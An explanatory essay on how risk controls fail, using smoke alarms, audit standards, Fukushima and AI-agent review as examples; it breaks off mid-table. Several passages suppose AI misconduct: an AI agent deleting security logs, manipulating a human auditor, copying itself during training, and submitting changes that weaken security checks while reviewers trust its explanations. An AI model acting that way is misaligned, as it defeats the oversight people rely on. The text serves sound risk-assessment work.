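# Three ways a risk control can fail, and how each changes the next risk assessment

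## What risk controls and precursors are, and the three ways a control fails

A risk control is a measure taken to make a harm less likely or less severe. Guard rails, vaccinations, second signatures on large payments and filters that block dangerous requests to an AI model are all controls. Organisations choose controls through risk assessment, and they reassess later because circumstances change and controls can fail. An assessor reviewing a failed control needs to know how it failed, because different failures need different remedies. For example, replacing the battery won't fix an alarm that has the wrong sensor.

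An ordinary smoke alarm can fail in all three ways. First, it doesn't detect carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas that a faulty boiler can give off without any smoke. Anyone who reads the packaging can find this out before buying. Second, if the battery is dead, the alarm stays silent in the kind of fire it was designed to detect, and the household, which thinks the alarm works, finds out during the fire. Third, an alarm that works perfectly may go off whenever somebody fries bacon. After a few months the household stops reacting to it, and perhaps to other alarms as well.

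### Risk, precursors and controls

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two senses in which standards bodies use the word "risk". ISO 31000, the general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes possible gains. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it more narrowly as the probability and severity of harm to people. The narrower sense is the useful one for judging safety controls. Ziosi and colleagues also divide risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. A *round* is one pass through identifying risks, analysing them, choosing controls and checking the result.

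A *precursor* is an event or condition that can lead to a harm if nothing intervenes. A cigarette smouldering in a sofa is a precursor of death by fire. A cracked boiler flue is a precursor of death by poisoning, and this condition can last for months before anyone is harmed.

Controls act at different points between precursor and harm. A preventive control keeps the harmful event from happening, and a mitigating control limits the damage once it has begun. A smoke alarm is a mitigating control because it gives people time to get out but doesn't stop a fire from starting. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, makes much the same distinction between "prevention" and "recovery" controls, and uses a separate term, "assurance", for checking that either kind works.

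The risk of dying in a home fire is 60 per cent lower where there are working smoke alarms, according to a release from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a US standards and research body, in Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024). Safety+Health's *Nearly 60 percent of home fire deaths involve missing, malfunctioning smoke alarms* gives a figure of 54 per cent for 2012 to 2016. The alarms may not account for all of the difference, because households that keep them working are probably more careful in other ways too. Many people still die in fires where the alarm sounded.

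Two quantities describe how a control deals with a precursor. *Coverage* is the share of the precursor's occurrences that the control is designed to handle. *Failure on demand* is the probability that the control does not work when an occurrence within its coverage requires it to. The two are easily confused, and fire statisticians take care to separate them. In a fact sheet of September 2015, NFPA sorted home fires into four groups. No alarm was present in 27 per cent of fires, 12 per cent were too small to trigger one, an alarm operated in 53 per cent, and an alarm was present but did not operate in 8 per cent. The small fires are not evidence about whether alarms are reliable, because they lie outside coverage. Among the other fires where an alarm was present, there were 8 failures for every 53 successes, a failure on demand of about 13 per cent.

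The average covers types of alarm that differ widely in reliability. NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* reports that hardwired alarms operated in 94 per cent of the fires large enough to trigger them, and battery-powered alarms in 81 per cent. Hardwired alarms therefore failed on demand 6 per cent of the time, and battery-powered alarms 19 per cent.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. It includes risks that have no control, failures of existing controls, and harms the controls themselves cause. The risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, which *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) reproduces, defines residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". An assessor could misread this as covering only the risks that have no control.

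### Three kinds of failure

A *known inability* is a precursor, or part of one, that people know in advance the control does not handle. For example, a smoke alarm does not detect carbon monoxide. Other cases are less obvious. According to the Safety+Health account, people who died in homes where the alarm worked were more likely to have a disability, to be at least 75 years old, to have been close to where the fire started, or to have been fighting it. A warning is of limited use to someone who cannot leave the room, so an assessor who counts every sounding alarm as a life saved has set coverage too high.

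To find a known inability, the assessor needs to know what the designers intended and which precursors exist where the control will operate. Most of this is desk work that the assessor can do before the control is installed.

An *unexpected failure* occurs when a control does not do what people designed it to do and believed it would do, for a technical, organisational or human reason. The belief is essential to the definition. *Nearly all US households have smoke alarms but CO alarm awareness lags*, published by SDM, describes a US consumer safety survey that asked households about their alarms and also had the alarms tested. About 16 per cent of the households that believed all their alarms worked found at least one problem during testing, such as a dead battery. Such problems come to light only in a test or a fire, not from reading the manual.

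The same rule applies in financial auditing. *AS 2201*, the US standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) for audits of companies' financial controls, requires auditors to test a control directly. They may not infer that it works because no misstatement was found. A year with no detected misstatements is weak evidence that the control works, because there may have been no errors for it to catch.

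Controls fail unexpectedly for many reasons, and the visible fault often explains the least. In *Why do risk events occur?*, a speech he gave as chief risk officer of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Rosenberg (2018) traced weaknesses in controls to human, technical and organisational factors, and warned against settling quickly on human error as the root cause. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) uses a method that looks for ways the control of a system can go wrong, and gives examples of such causes at an AI developer: a bug that leaves an AI system's memory intact after a reset that should have erased it, a security team without the authority to enforce a shutdown when research managers resist, and a human auditor whom the system manipulates. These scenarios are hypothetical, but they show how little a purely technical test would cover.

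A *system-generated risk* is a new risk that exists in the wider system only because somebody added a control. In *When the Control Becomes the Risk*, a column for internal auditors, Soileau (2020) describes her smoke alarm going off at 3:30 a.m. for no reason. Her child raced down the stairs, the dog panicked, and the noise lasted nearly 15 minutes because nobody could switch the alarm off. Nobody was hurt, but the alarm alone had created the hazard of a child running down a dark staircase.

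Cooking causes 73 per cent of nuisance alarms and low-battery chirps account for another 8 per cent, according to figures that the US product-testing organisation UL took from a 2014 report. The chirp is itself a control, meant to prevent a dead battery, but it adds to the annoyance that makes people take alarms down.

Of the three failures, a system-generated risk takes the widest knowledge to find. The assessor has to know the people and the other controls around the new one, and compare the situation with what it would have been without the control. Design documents and device tests don't provide that comparison. As Rosenberg summarises him, the sociologist Charles Perrow, who analysed the meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, thought that barriers make a system more complex and harder to see into, and that defences against small problems can cause larger ones. *Beyond Normal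 Accidents and High Reliability* argues that Perrow recognised a real difficulty but was unnecessarily pessimistic about dealing with it. An assessor doesn't have to settle that dispute, because both sides expect safety measures in complex systems to have unplanned effects.

The kinds of failure can also overlap. According to NFPA's 2015 fact sheet, 46 per cent of alarms that were present but did not operate had missing or disconnected batteries, and 24 per cent had dead batteries. Nuisance alarms were the leading reason for disconnection. For example, cooking smoke sets off a false alarm, someone removes the battery, and the alarm then stays silent in a real fire. An older white paper from the Public/Private Fire Safety Council, a US group of federal agencies and private organisations, estimated that a fifth of American homes had alarms but none that worked. Nearly half of the households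 that gave a reason blamed nuisance alarms. People can reasonably disagree about which kind of failure it is when an alarm has been disabled for this reason.

The division into these three kinds has no clear author. Its parts appear separately, in fields that do not cite each other much. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) divides failures to sense, decide or intervene into predictable shortfalls of configuration and cases of "not operating as intended", which is close to the distinction between known inability and unexpected failure. The International Risk Governance Council's list of common deficits in risk governance (IRGC 2018) has an entry for anticipating the side effects of risk management, separate from designing and enforcing the measures. It seems safest to treat the three-part division as a way of sorting failures rather than an established theory of why controls fail. Its value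 depends on whether it changes what an assessor does.

### How the three combine

Simple arithmetic gives one reason to think that it does. Suppose a precursor occurs *f* times a year and every unhandled occurrence leads to one harm. The control has coverage *k* and failure on demand *q*, and it causes *g* additional harms a year of the same severity.

Of the *f* occurrences, *f*(1 − *k*) fall outside coverage, and all of them end in harm. The other *fk* fall within coverage, and the control fails in a fraction *q* of those. Adding the new harms gives

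yearly harm = *f*(1 − *k*) + *fkq* + *g*

with one term for each kind of failure: known inability, unexpected failure, system-generated risk. The sum is the residual risk.

Suppose a landlord with many flats has 50 dangerous events a year, 45 smoky fires and 5 carbon monoxide leaks. The landlord then fits smoke alarms in every flat. Here *f* = 50 and *k* = 0.9. Let *q* be 0.02, which is better than NFPA's figure for hardwired alarms, and suppose false alarms cause one bad fall a year, so *g* = 1. (A fall is usually less harmful than a poisoning, but the calculation counts each as one unit so they can be added.) The yearly harm is 5 + 0.9 + 1 = 6.9, compared with 50 without alarms.

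Of three steps the landlord could take next, halving the gap in coverage would prevent the most harm. Fitting carbon monoxide alarms in the flats where half of the leaks occur raises *k* to 0.95. The sum becomes 2.5 + 0.95 + 1 = 4.45, a saving of 2.45 harms a year. The saving is slightly below 2.5 because the new alarms also fail 2 per cent of the time. The sum leaves out any false alarms they might cause. Halving the falls would save 0.5 harms a year, and monthly testing that halves *q* to 0.01 would save 0.45.

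In this example, raising coverage by one percentage point prevents 0.49 harms a year and lowering *q* by one point prevents 0.45, so point for point they are nearly equal. The coverage gap matters more because it is 10 points wide, while *q* is only 2 points. In general, halving the gap prevents *f*(1 − *k*)(1 − *q*)/2 harms and halving *q* prevents *fkq*/2, so halving the gap prevents more exactly when the gap, 1 − *k*, is larger than *q*.

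If the alarms are battery-powered, NFPA's 19 per cent replaces the 2 per cent, and the yearly harm rises to 5 + 8.55 + 1 = 14.55. Halving *q* would then prevent about 4.3 harms a year and halving the gap about 2.0, so the landlord should now deal with the batteries first. An assessor who had only a combined count of all three kinds of "alarm failures" could not tell these two situations apart.

We need a rule for what to count in *g* because of cases like the removed battery. A household that ignores its alarm in a real fire is roughly where it would have been with no alarm, so that loss belongs in *q*. Only harms that would not have happened without the control belong in *g*. Examples are the fall on the stairs, extra fires if people leave pans unattended because they trust the alarm, and a poisoning that happens because a family tired of false smoke alarms also ignores the carbon monoxide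 alarm. The control does more good than harm if *fk*(1 − *q*) exceeds *g*. Here the values are 44.1 and 1, so it passes easily. A control with the same side effects might not pass if its precursor were rare.

The formula is for one control. If two alarms in a hallway each have *q* = 0.02 and fail independently, multiplying the two values gives a 4 in 10,000 chance that both fail. But if both alarms run on one mains circuit with no backup, a single power cut disables both. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which two or more controls fail together for one shared reason.

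Estimating the probabilities is a harder problem. The method of breaking a failure into smaller events, giving each a probability and combining them grew up in the nuclear and aerospace industries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that this method assumes people can largely identify and specify the ways of failing in advance. That assumption is reasonable for a dead battery but much less so for *g*, since people usually discover side effects when they happen.

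*q* is also hard to estimate for controls that contain machine learning. Engineers can measure how often a hardware component fails at random, but *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that the scale and random behaviour of machine-learning models rule out the same kind of quantification. An assessor of an AI filter will often have only a wide range for *q*, but that can be enough to compare the terms. If the gap in coverage is 10 per cent and *q* is between 1 and 9 per cent, halving the gap reduces risk more than halving *q*, wherever *q* falls in that range.

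### Deficient in design, deficient in operation

Auditors have long sorted control failures into two categories instead of three. Under AS 2201, a deficiency in design exists when a necessary control is missing, or when a control would not meet its objective even if it operated as designed. A deficiency in operation exists when a well-designed control does not operate as designed, or when the person performing it lacks the authority or skill to do it well. The distinction is older than AS 2201. The PCAOB's *Communications About Control Deficiencies in an Audit of Financial Statements*, which the board has since replaced, defines a deficiency in design in much the same way.

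The auditors' categories of design and operation only partly match known inability and unexpected failure, respectively, because auditors classify a failure by where the fault lies, while the three-part division is based on what people knew beforehand. The smoke alarm shows the difference if the household wants protection from both fire and carbon monoxide.

| Case | Auditors' category | Three-part division |
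|---|---|---|
| The alarm cannot sense carbon monoxide, as its packaging states | Deficiency in design | Known inability |
| The sensor misses slow, smouldering fires that its makers believed it would catch | Deficiency in design | Unexpected failure |
| The battery is dead | Deficiency in operation | Unexpected failure |
| The alarm catches every fire, and somebody falls on the stairs during a false alarm | None | System-generated risk |

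The smouldering fire and the carbon monoxide leak affect the next risk assessment quite differently, even though an auditor would group them together because both faults lie in the design. The household could have planned for the leak from the first day by adding a second alarm. Nobody knew about the blind spot for smouldering fires, so the household had no way to plan for it, and learning of it gives the household reason to doubt the maker's other claims.

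AS 2201 treats known limits separately from deficiencies. A note to its definitions lists lapses of judgement, collusion and improper override by management as inherent limitations of financial controls. It describes them as "known features" of the process, and says a company can build in safeguards that reduce the risk but don't remove it. These limitations amount to known inability, and an auditor can record them without finding anything wrong with the control.

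The two categories don't cover system-generated risk because auditors judge a control against a control objective, a specific target such as preventing or detecting a certain kind of misstatement. A control that meets its objective is considered effective, whatever else it does. Safety standards are often broader than audits of financial reporting. ISO 14971, for example, requires medical device manufacturers to check whether a control has introduced new hazards. Suppose a company requires a second signature on every invoice. The rule is well designed for catching errors, and staff follow it, but it delays so much work that managers start lending each other their passwords. A good auditor may well discover the shared passwords and would report them as a deficiency in the company's access controls, but nothing in the two categories would lead anyone to trace the problem back to the second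 signature.

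## Setting out the precursors and what each control is claimed to do

An assessor recognises a failure by comparing what a control did with what somebody claimed it would do. A vague claim makes this comparison impossible. For example, a company that lists "human review of outputs" among its controls can say after almost any incident that the review took place. The first step is therefore to describe what each control is supposed to do, precisely enough that two people looking at the same incident would agree on whether the control had failed.

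### The control record

A *control record* describes what one control does about one precursor. A control that acts on two precursors gets two records, because its coverage and failure on demand may differ between the precursors. Each record has seven fields, and the table shows a completed record for the landlord's smoke alarms.

| Field | Entry for the smoke alarms | Failure the field can expose |
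|---|---|---|
| Precursor | A smoky fire in an occupied flat | Known inability: a precursor, such as a carbon monoxide leak, that appears in no record |
| Action | The alarm sounds within a minute of smoke reaching it, and the residents leave | Unexpected failure: a fire within the conditions where this does not happen |
| Conditions | The residents can hear the alarm and leave without help | Known inability: fires where they cannot |
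| Evidence | A monthly press of the test button | Unexpected failure: the button sounds the horn but puts no smoke in the sensor |
| Owner | The caretaker, who can replace an alarm without asking | Unexpected failure: nobody acts on a fault |
| Depends on | Mains power or a charged backup battery | Unexpected failure, including several alarms failing together |
| Others affected | Neighbours, the fire brigade, children asleep upstairs | System-generated risk |

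Conditions and dependencies are easy to mix up. Conditions set a control's coverage by describing the occurrences its designers meant it to handle. Dependencies are the things that must be working when such an occurrence happens. A deaf resident falls outside the alarm's conditions, whereas a dead battery is a broken dependency. If the landlord moved "a working battery" into the conditions, every fire with a dead battery would count as a known inability, and the alarm would hardly ever count as having failed. Long lists of conditions can hide failures in this way, so they should make an assessor suspicious.

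The fields also supply the quantities in the formula for yearly harm. Comparing the precursor with the conditions gives the gap in coverage, 1 − *k*. The evidence gives an estimate of *q*, and the list of people affected suggests what might belong in *g*.

The precursor field needs more than a label such as "misuse". According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a well-formed risk scenario should contain the initiating hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the points where existing barriers may succeed or fail, and the final harm. With this information, an assessor can say where in the sequence the control acts.

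The evidence field needs a pass mark set before the test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies a similar rule to the safety plans that AI developers publish. A developer should pair each threshold for measured danger with a threshold for how well its controls must perform, and use risk modelling to justify the claim that this performance keeps residual risk tolerable. The developer should also commit to pausing if the controls fall short.

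A team that fills in these fields from memory will mostly write down what it already believes. Safety engineers have developed more systematic methods, each better suited to some fields than others.

### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram gives an overview of the controls around a single event. Koessler and Schuett (2023) explain how to make one in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a review of risk assessment techniques for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that performs as well as people or better on a wide range of cognitive tasks.

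The team writes an undesired event in the middle of the page, typically the moment people lose control of a hazard. It lists the causes on the left and the consequences on the right, and draws a line from each to the middle. Then it places preventive controls on the left-hand lines and mitigating controls on the right-hand ones.

In one of Koessler and Schuett's examples, the central event is that users get round the limits on how many requests they may send to an AI model. Users might do this by opening several accounts, stealing other people's access keys or sharing one key between devices. The preventive controls include authentication and a cap on the number of devices per key. One consequence is that somebody collects enough of the model's answers to train another model on them. The controls on the consequence side are automated alerts for abnormal usage, human review and account suspensions.

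A more detailed bow-tie also shows *escalation factors*, the conditions that could make a control fail or weaken, and further controls against them. The team can add the maintenance, training and audits that keep the controls working. These additions correspond closely to the dependencies and evidence in a control record.

The diagram is quick to draw and good at exposing known inabilities, because a line with no control on it is easy to see. It is much weaker on interactions. Koessler and Schuett warn that it assumes a linear chain of causes and often makes existing knowledge explicit without generating new knowledge. Another of their examples, an AI model that copies itself during training, shows a danger in counting barriers. Physical access controls appear on both sides of the event, first to prevent the copying and then to limit its consequences. A reader could count them as two layers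 of protection, but whatever defeats those controls may remove both layers at once, which is known as a common-cause failure.

A bow-tie also has no line for harm that a control causes. An interviewer can fill some of these gaps by asking questions. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), researchers asked developers of AI agents to draw a bow-tie for a risk they had tried to reduce. For each preventive control, the interview script includes a question about the trade-offs the team had to make. The answers could go straight into the "others affected" field.

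### Fault trees and event trees

Fault trees and event trees attach probabilities to the two halves of a bow-tie. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale application of both.

A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards to its causes, joining them with AND and OR. Take the failure "the alarm stays silent in a smoky fire". This happens if dust has blocked the sensor, OR if the mains supply is off AND the backup battery is dead. Suppose that the sensor is blocked in 1.9 per cent of fires, the mains supply is off in 1 per cent, and one battery in ten is dead. If these faults are independent, the probability of silence is

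*q* ≈ 0.019 + (0.01 × 0.1) = 0.02

after leaving out a tiny correction for fires where both branches occur. The smallest combinations of faults that produce the failure are *minimal cut sets*. Here one set is the blocked sensor alone, and the other is the power cut together with the dead battery. The blocked sensor accounts for about 95 per cent of the failures, so the landlord should clean the sensors before buying batteries.

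An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event and branches wherever a control or a person may succeed or fail. The landlord has 45 smoky fires a year. With *q* at 0.02, the alarm sounds in 44.1 of them and stays silent in 0.9. The next branch is whether everybody can leave without help. If somebody needs help in one fire in ten, about 4.4 of the fires with a working alarm still end in harm, nearly five times the number in which the alarm stays silent. The earlier calculation treated all 45 fires as covered. With this branch added, only 40.5 of the 50 dangerous events are covered, and *k* falls from 0.9 to 0.81.

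The arithmetic depends on the independence assumption. Suppose many of the fires start in the wiring, so that the mains supply is off in 30 per cent of them rather than 1 per cent. The power-and-battery branch then contributes 0.03, and *q* rises to almost 0.05, even though the alarms are the same. The precursor disables something the control depends on, and an assessor who took the power-cut figure from an ordinary week would miss this.

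AI makes this problem worse. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that most current models of AI risk assume their parameters are independent, although this is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Checking every pair of parameters soon becomes laborious, since 5 parameters make 10 pairs and 10 make 45. Touzet and colleagues add that attackers learn. If the first hundred phishing attempts fail, the attacker uses those failures to design the next attempt, so the failure rate from the first hundred may overstate how often later attempts will fail.

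Probabilistic risk assessment, the wider practice that uses these trees, also relies on failure rates for components. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that modern neural networks don't divide easily into components. In their adaptation, assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and document the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. They also work through a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, so that they don't assess only the hazards people usually talk about.

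Bands avoid false precision, but they don't solve the problem of checking the result. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that even near misses are poorly documented. Participants in the workshop behind that paper thought many current models might be lower bounds on risk, because the models include only a fraction of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can't establish that a system is safe enough, but it may still help someone choose between controls, since two models can give very different estimates of expected damage and still show that the same control would reduce it most.

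Trees work best for unexpected technical failures, though an event tree can also reveal a known inability, such as that of the residents who cannot leave. Trees tend to miss system-generated risks because of where they start. The landlord's event tree starts with a fire, so it leaves out false alarms, which happen when there is no fire.

### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from commands and feedback. It builds on Leveson's argument in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents can happen without any component failing. Slides published by INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, list fault trees among the methods for things that are both unreliable and unsafe, and name STPA for those that are unsafe but not unreliable.

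Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the procedure into four steps.

1. The analysts define the losses they want to avoid, the hazards (states of the system that could lead to those losses) and the boundary of the system.
2. They draw the control structure. This shows who or what gives commands, what receives them, and what feedback comes back.
3. They go through each command, or *control action*, and look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
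4. They work out how each of those circumstances could arise.

In the third step, the analysts check four ways a control action can be unsafe. The table applies them to a smoke alarm and to an operator who can shut down an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself).

| Control action is unsafe when | The alarm sounds | The operator shuts down the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Smoke reaches the sensor and the alarm stays silent | The agent deletes security logs and nobody intervenes |
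| Wrongly given | Frying bacon sets the alarm off, and a child falls on the stairs | The shutdown interrupts a harmless database update and corrupts the records |
| Mistimed | A smouldering fire fills the room before the alarm sounds | The shutdown comes after the agent has sent out harmful material |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The alarm goes quiet before everyone is awake, or drowns out a firefighter's instructions | The agent restarts before anyone has found the cause, or stays off while a hospital needs it |

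Each entry in a control record should be specific. Training slides from IPA, a Japanese government IT agency, divide an unsafe control action into the controller, whether it gave the command, the command and the context. In a chemical reactor, for example, the computer gives the command to close the water valve while the catalyst valve is open. The context matters most for the record because closing the water valve is harmless at other times.

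For the fourth step, Thomas (2025) provides a diagram of possible causes in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, including a controller with an inaccurate model of the process, late or missing feedback, two controllers giving conflicting commands, and gradual change in the equipment. Koessler and Schuett give an example from aircraft braking. During an anti-skid manoeuvre, the wheel-speed signals may briefly drop to zero, and two separate controllers may both reach a false conclusion about the wheels.

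Of the methods here, STPA is the most likely to reveal a system-generated risk, because the analysts must consider what happens when somebody gives a command wrongly or for too long. They must also consider timing, which a bow-tie leaves out. But Koessler and Schuett advise drawing the system's boundary around things the organisation has some control over, which makes it easy to overlook harm to people outside that boundary, where many side effects occur. STPA also doesn't produce probabilities, so the landlord can't use it to decide whether to deal with the batteries or the bacon first.

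STPA's inventors claim that it identifies more causes than older methods, but this is disputed. Koessler and Schuett also report the view that it finds different causes rather than more, which would be a reason to use it alongside another method. They recommend starting with a bow-tie and using STPA for complicated issues, because it takes a long time to learn and apply.

### What reviews and trials on advanced AI found

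Koessler and Schuett chose ten techniques, including bow-ties and STPA, from a longer list. They left out fault and event trees, which they thought might be too simple on their own for catastrophic risks involving economic and political factors as well as technical ones. They reviewed how other industries use the techniques, so their review can't show how well any technique works inside an AI company.

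Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, come closer to a trial. They constructed a generic AI developer from public documents and examined what could go wrong when its own AI agents write code for it. They cite Koessler and Schuett when setting aside bow-ties and both kinds of tree, although Koessler and Schuett recommend bow-ties. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Carlucci and colleagues were interested in control that erodes gradually, with no clear triggering event to put in the middle of a diagram, and Koessler and Schuett accept that bow-ties suit complex interactions badly. A bow-tie still seems the sensible place to start for a first inventory of controls.

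Carlucci and colleagues used STPA and two related methods. One checks whether a planned control structure is complete. They applied it to developers' published safety frameworks and to legislation, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents described access controls and monitoring in some detail, but they named nobody to carry out four important actions: maintaining access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. They also gave a named officer the authority to expand the use of a model but named nobody with the authority to reduce it, so a control record would have blank owner fields for the unassigned responsibilities.

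The STPA analysis found controls that act too late. Even if no part has broken, the company's approval procedure might delay a safety team that has correctly decided to shut down an agent, or the warning might sit in a queue.

The remaining method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), looks for harm that arises from ordinary variation in how people and systems work. Carlucci and colleagues used it to identify a problem with human review. The agent submits its code with an explanation, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to confirm it instead of judging the code independently. They also noted that the AI model can be replaced overnight while the monitoring remains calibrated to the old one.

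Carlucci and colleagues had feared that public information would be too thin for any of the methods, but they found enough to build a plausible control structure and identify hazards. They could not confirm that the hazards occur. A missing name in a published framework doesn't prove that nobody inside the company has the job. Public documents describe how people intend to work, and only the developer has data on how they actually do. They also declined to rank their findings because they had no figures for how often anything happens. They propose that developers publish summary figures and give the full operational data to an auditor in confidence.

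The findings are best read as candidates for an insider to check. The researchers acknowledge that other analysts might draw a different control structure from the same sources. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, which may have influenced what they considered.

### Rewriting "human review of outputs"

The original entry doesn't specify a precursor, an owner, a pass mark or which outputs people review. The example below, with invented numbers, shows how a company might rewrite it for code written by an AI agent.

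| Field | Rewritten entry |
|---|---|
| Precursor | An agent writes a change that weakens a security check, and a developer submits it to the company's main codebase |
| Action | An engineer who did not instruct the agent reads the code before reading the agent's explanation, and blocks the change before it takes effect |
| Conditions | Changes of up to 400 lines to the main codebase; research code and commands that the agent runs while working are excluded |
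| Evidence | Each quarter the security team submits 50 changes with planted weaknesses; engineers must block at least 45; the last result was 46 |
| Owner | The head of platform security, who can halt all changes |
| Depends on | Software that rejects unapproved changes; no more than 15 reviews per engineer per day; a new test whenever the agent's model changes |
| Others affected | Developers waiting for approval, and teams that need urgent repairs |

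Once the company has written down the conditions under which the review is supposed to work, the assessor can tell what would count as a failure. If a 200-line change with a disabled password check passes review, the control has failed unexpectedly, and the assessor can look at the reviewer's workload and the date of the last test. If the damage came from a command the agent ran while working, the review never covered it. The company knew about this gap when it wrote the conditions, and it needs another control for such commands.

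Reviewers missed four of the 50 planted weaknesses, which gives an estimated failure on demand of 8 per cent. Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 19 per cent. The test met its pass mark, but the company can't conclude that reviewers miss fewer than one harmful change in ten, especially if the planted weaknesses are easier to spot than an agent's own.

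The 400-line limit may also lead developers in a hurry to split a large change into several small ones, each of which looks harmless to a different reviewer. An assessor working from the vague entry would have had no reason to look for this.

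## Recording what a control is known not to handle

Under the rewritten record, code review does not cover any command the agent runs while it works. Recording this gap doesn't protect anyone from those commands, but it lets the company decide what to do about them. At this stage the assessor tries to find as many such gaps as possible, and checks that a named person has decided how to handle each one.

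### Finding the gaps

Where a precursor varies in size, the assessor can write its full range next to the range the control's designers had in mind. The designers' range can be simple to work out, as it was for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where three reactors suffered severe damage after the tsunami of 11 March 2011. The construction permits put the emergency seawater pumps on bases 4 metres high and the reactor and turbine buildings on bases 10 metres high. Anyone with the drawings could have worked out the consequences before the plant opened. As the government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations explained in its interim report, a wave above 4 metres would end seawater cooling, and a wave above 10 metres would also knock out the emergency diesel generators and the direct-current power supply.

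The range of the precursor is harder to establish. In 2002 a subcommittee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating tsunami heights from past waves with reliable records. Those records go back only 300 or 400 years. Suppose tsunamis of a certain size strike at random, once every 1,000 years on average. The chance that a 400-year record contains none is e^(−0.4), or about 67 per cent. If they strike every 500 years on average, the chance is about 45 per cent. An assessor who takes the largest recorded event as the top of the range may well be setting the top too low.

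Designers often know more about a control's limits than they write down, so the assessor should ask them. The subcommittee discussed whether a wave could be higher than its method predicted, but left this out of the final document, along with any limits on the method's use. The Investigation Committee thought a written list of limits might have led regulators to take more care over tsunamis when they later revised their guide to earthquake design.

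It also helps to ask what the designers assume other people will do, and how quickly. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), required backup batteries for its communication equipment to last at least one hour because it assumed that somebody would restore mains power within that time. The batteries for the plant's mobile phone system exceeded the requirement, lasting about three hours, but the phones still began to fail on the first evening.

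The assessor compares the list of precursors with the list of controls to find precursors that have no control. Japan's safety design guide listed tsunamis among the natural events that reactor designers had to consider. The operators' programmes for managing severe accidents, completed in 2002, covered only internal events such as mechanical failure and human error. When officials began this work in 1992, they meant to include fires and earthquakes, but they never did. Comparing the guide with the programmes would have shown that the programmes had no plan for a tsunami.

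### Four sources of known inability

Which fixes will work depends on why a control can't handle a precursor. If an event exceeds the control's design range, a larger version of the same control, such as a higher wall or a bigger battery, may be enough. Such events can also cause common-cause failures, since a wave that floods one generator room will probably flood the next one too.

More capacity doesn't help if the control can't detect the precursor. For example, a filter that checks each conversation with an AI model separately can't recognise a harmful request spread over several conversations. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers test many controls on short exchanges, although the most severe harms may build up gradually. A filter could pass every such test and still miss these harms.

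A control can also detect the precursor but respond too late. To find this gap, the assessor compares the time available with the time the response takes. According to NAIIC's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), from a separate parliamentary inquiry, the tsunami peaked at 15:37 and the core of Unit 1 began to be uncovered at about 18:10, so the time available was roughly two and a half hours. The site superintendent told staff at about 17:12 to consider pumping in water with fire engines, but no team thought the instruction was meant for them, and contractors had always operated the engines. Water reached the reactor about 11 hours later. TEPCO had never included fire engines in its accident plans. If it had, one timed drill would probably have exposed the problem.

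An actor may also be too capable for the control. Unlike a high wave, a capable attacker looks for the gap. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on AI models from seven companies. They also discuss "unlearning", which suppresses a model's harmful abilities in most situations, although a determined user can often restore them with further training. The coverage of such a control means little unless the record also describes the actor, because the same control might cover nearly all curious teenagers but hardly any professional criminals.

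### Choosing what to do about a gap

An organisation can redesign the control, add a different one, restrict use, stop the activity or accept the gap. For the agent's unreviewed commands, the company could redesign the review so that software holds every command until an engineer approves it. It could add a different control by running the agent on an isolated copy of the codebase, where a bad command does little damage. It could restrict the agent to projects that involve no customer data, or withdraw it until one of these measures is ready. It could also carry on as before and accept the risk.

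According to Ziosi and colleagues, ISO/IEC Guide 51 ranks inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and instructions to users last. Safety built into a product is likely to last, whereas guards can fail and people can ignore instructions. A restriction on use could rank near the top or the bottom, depending on how the company enforces it. Removing the agent's access to customer data is a much stronger control than telling developers not to use the agent with that data.

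A new control should not depend on anything the precursor destroys. TEPCO's plan for a total loss of power relied on electricity from a neighbouring reactor, but the tsunami disabled several reactors at once. One air-cooled emergency generator at Unit 6, which did not need the seawater pumps, kept running, and Units 5 and 6 shut down without core damage.

### What an acceptance must record

No organisation can close every gap, so accepting one is often reasonable, but somebody has to be able to examine that decision later. The record should state who accepted the gap, what estimate they relied on, how long the acceptance lasts, and what would reopen the decision. Here is an invented example for the agent's commands.

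| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
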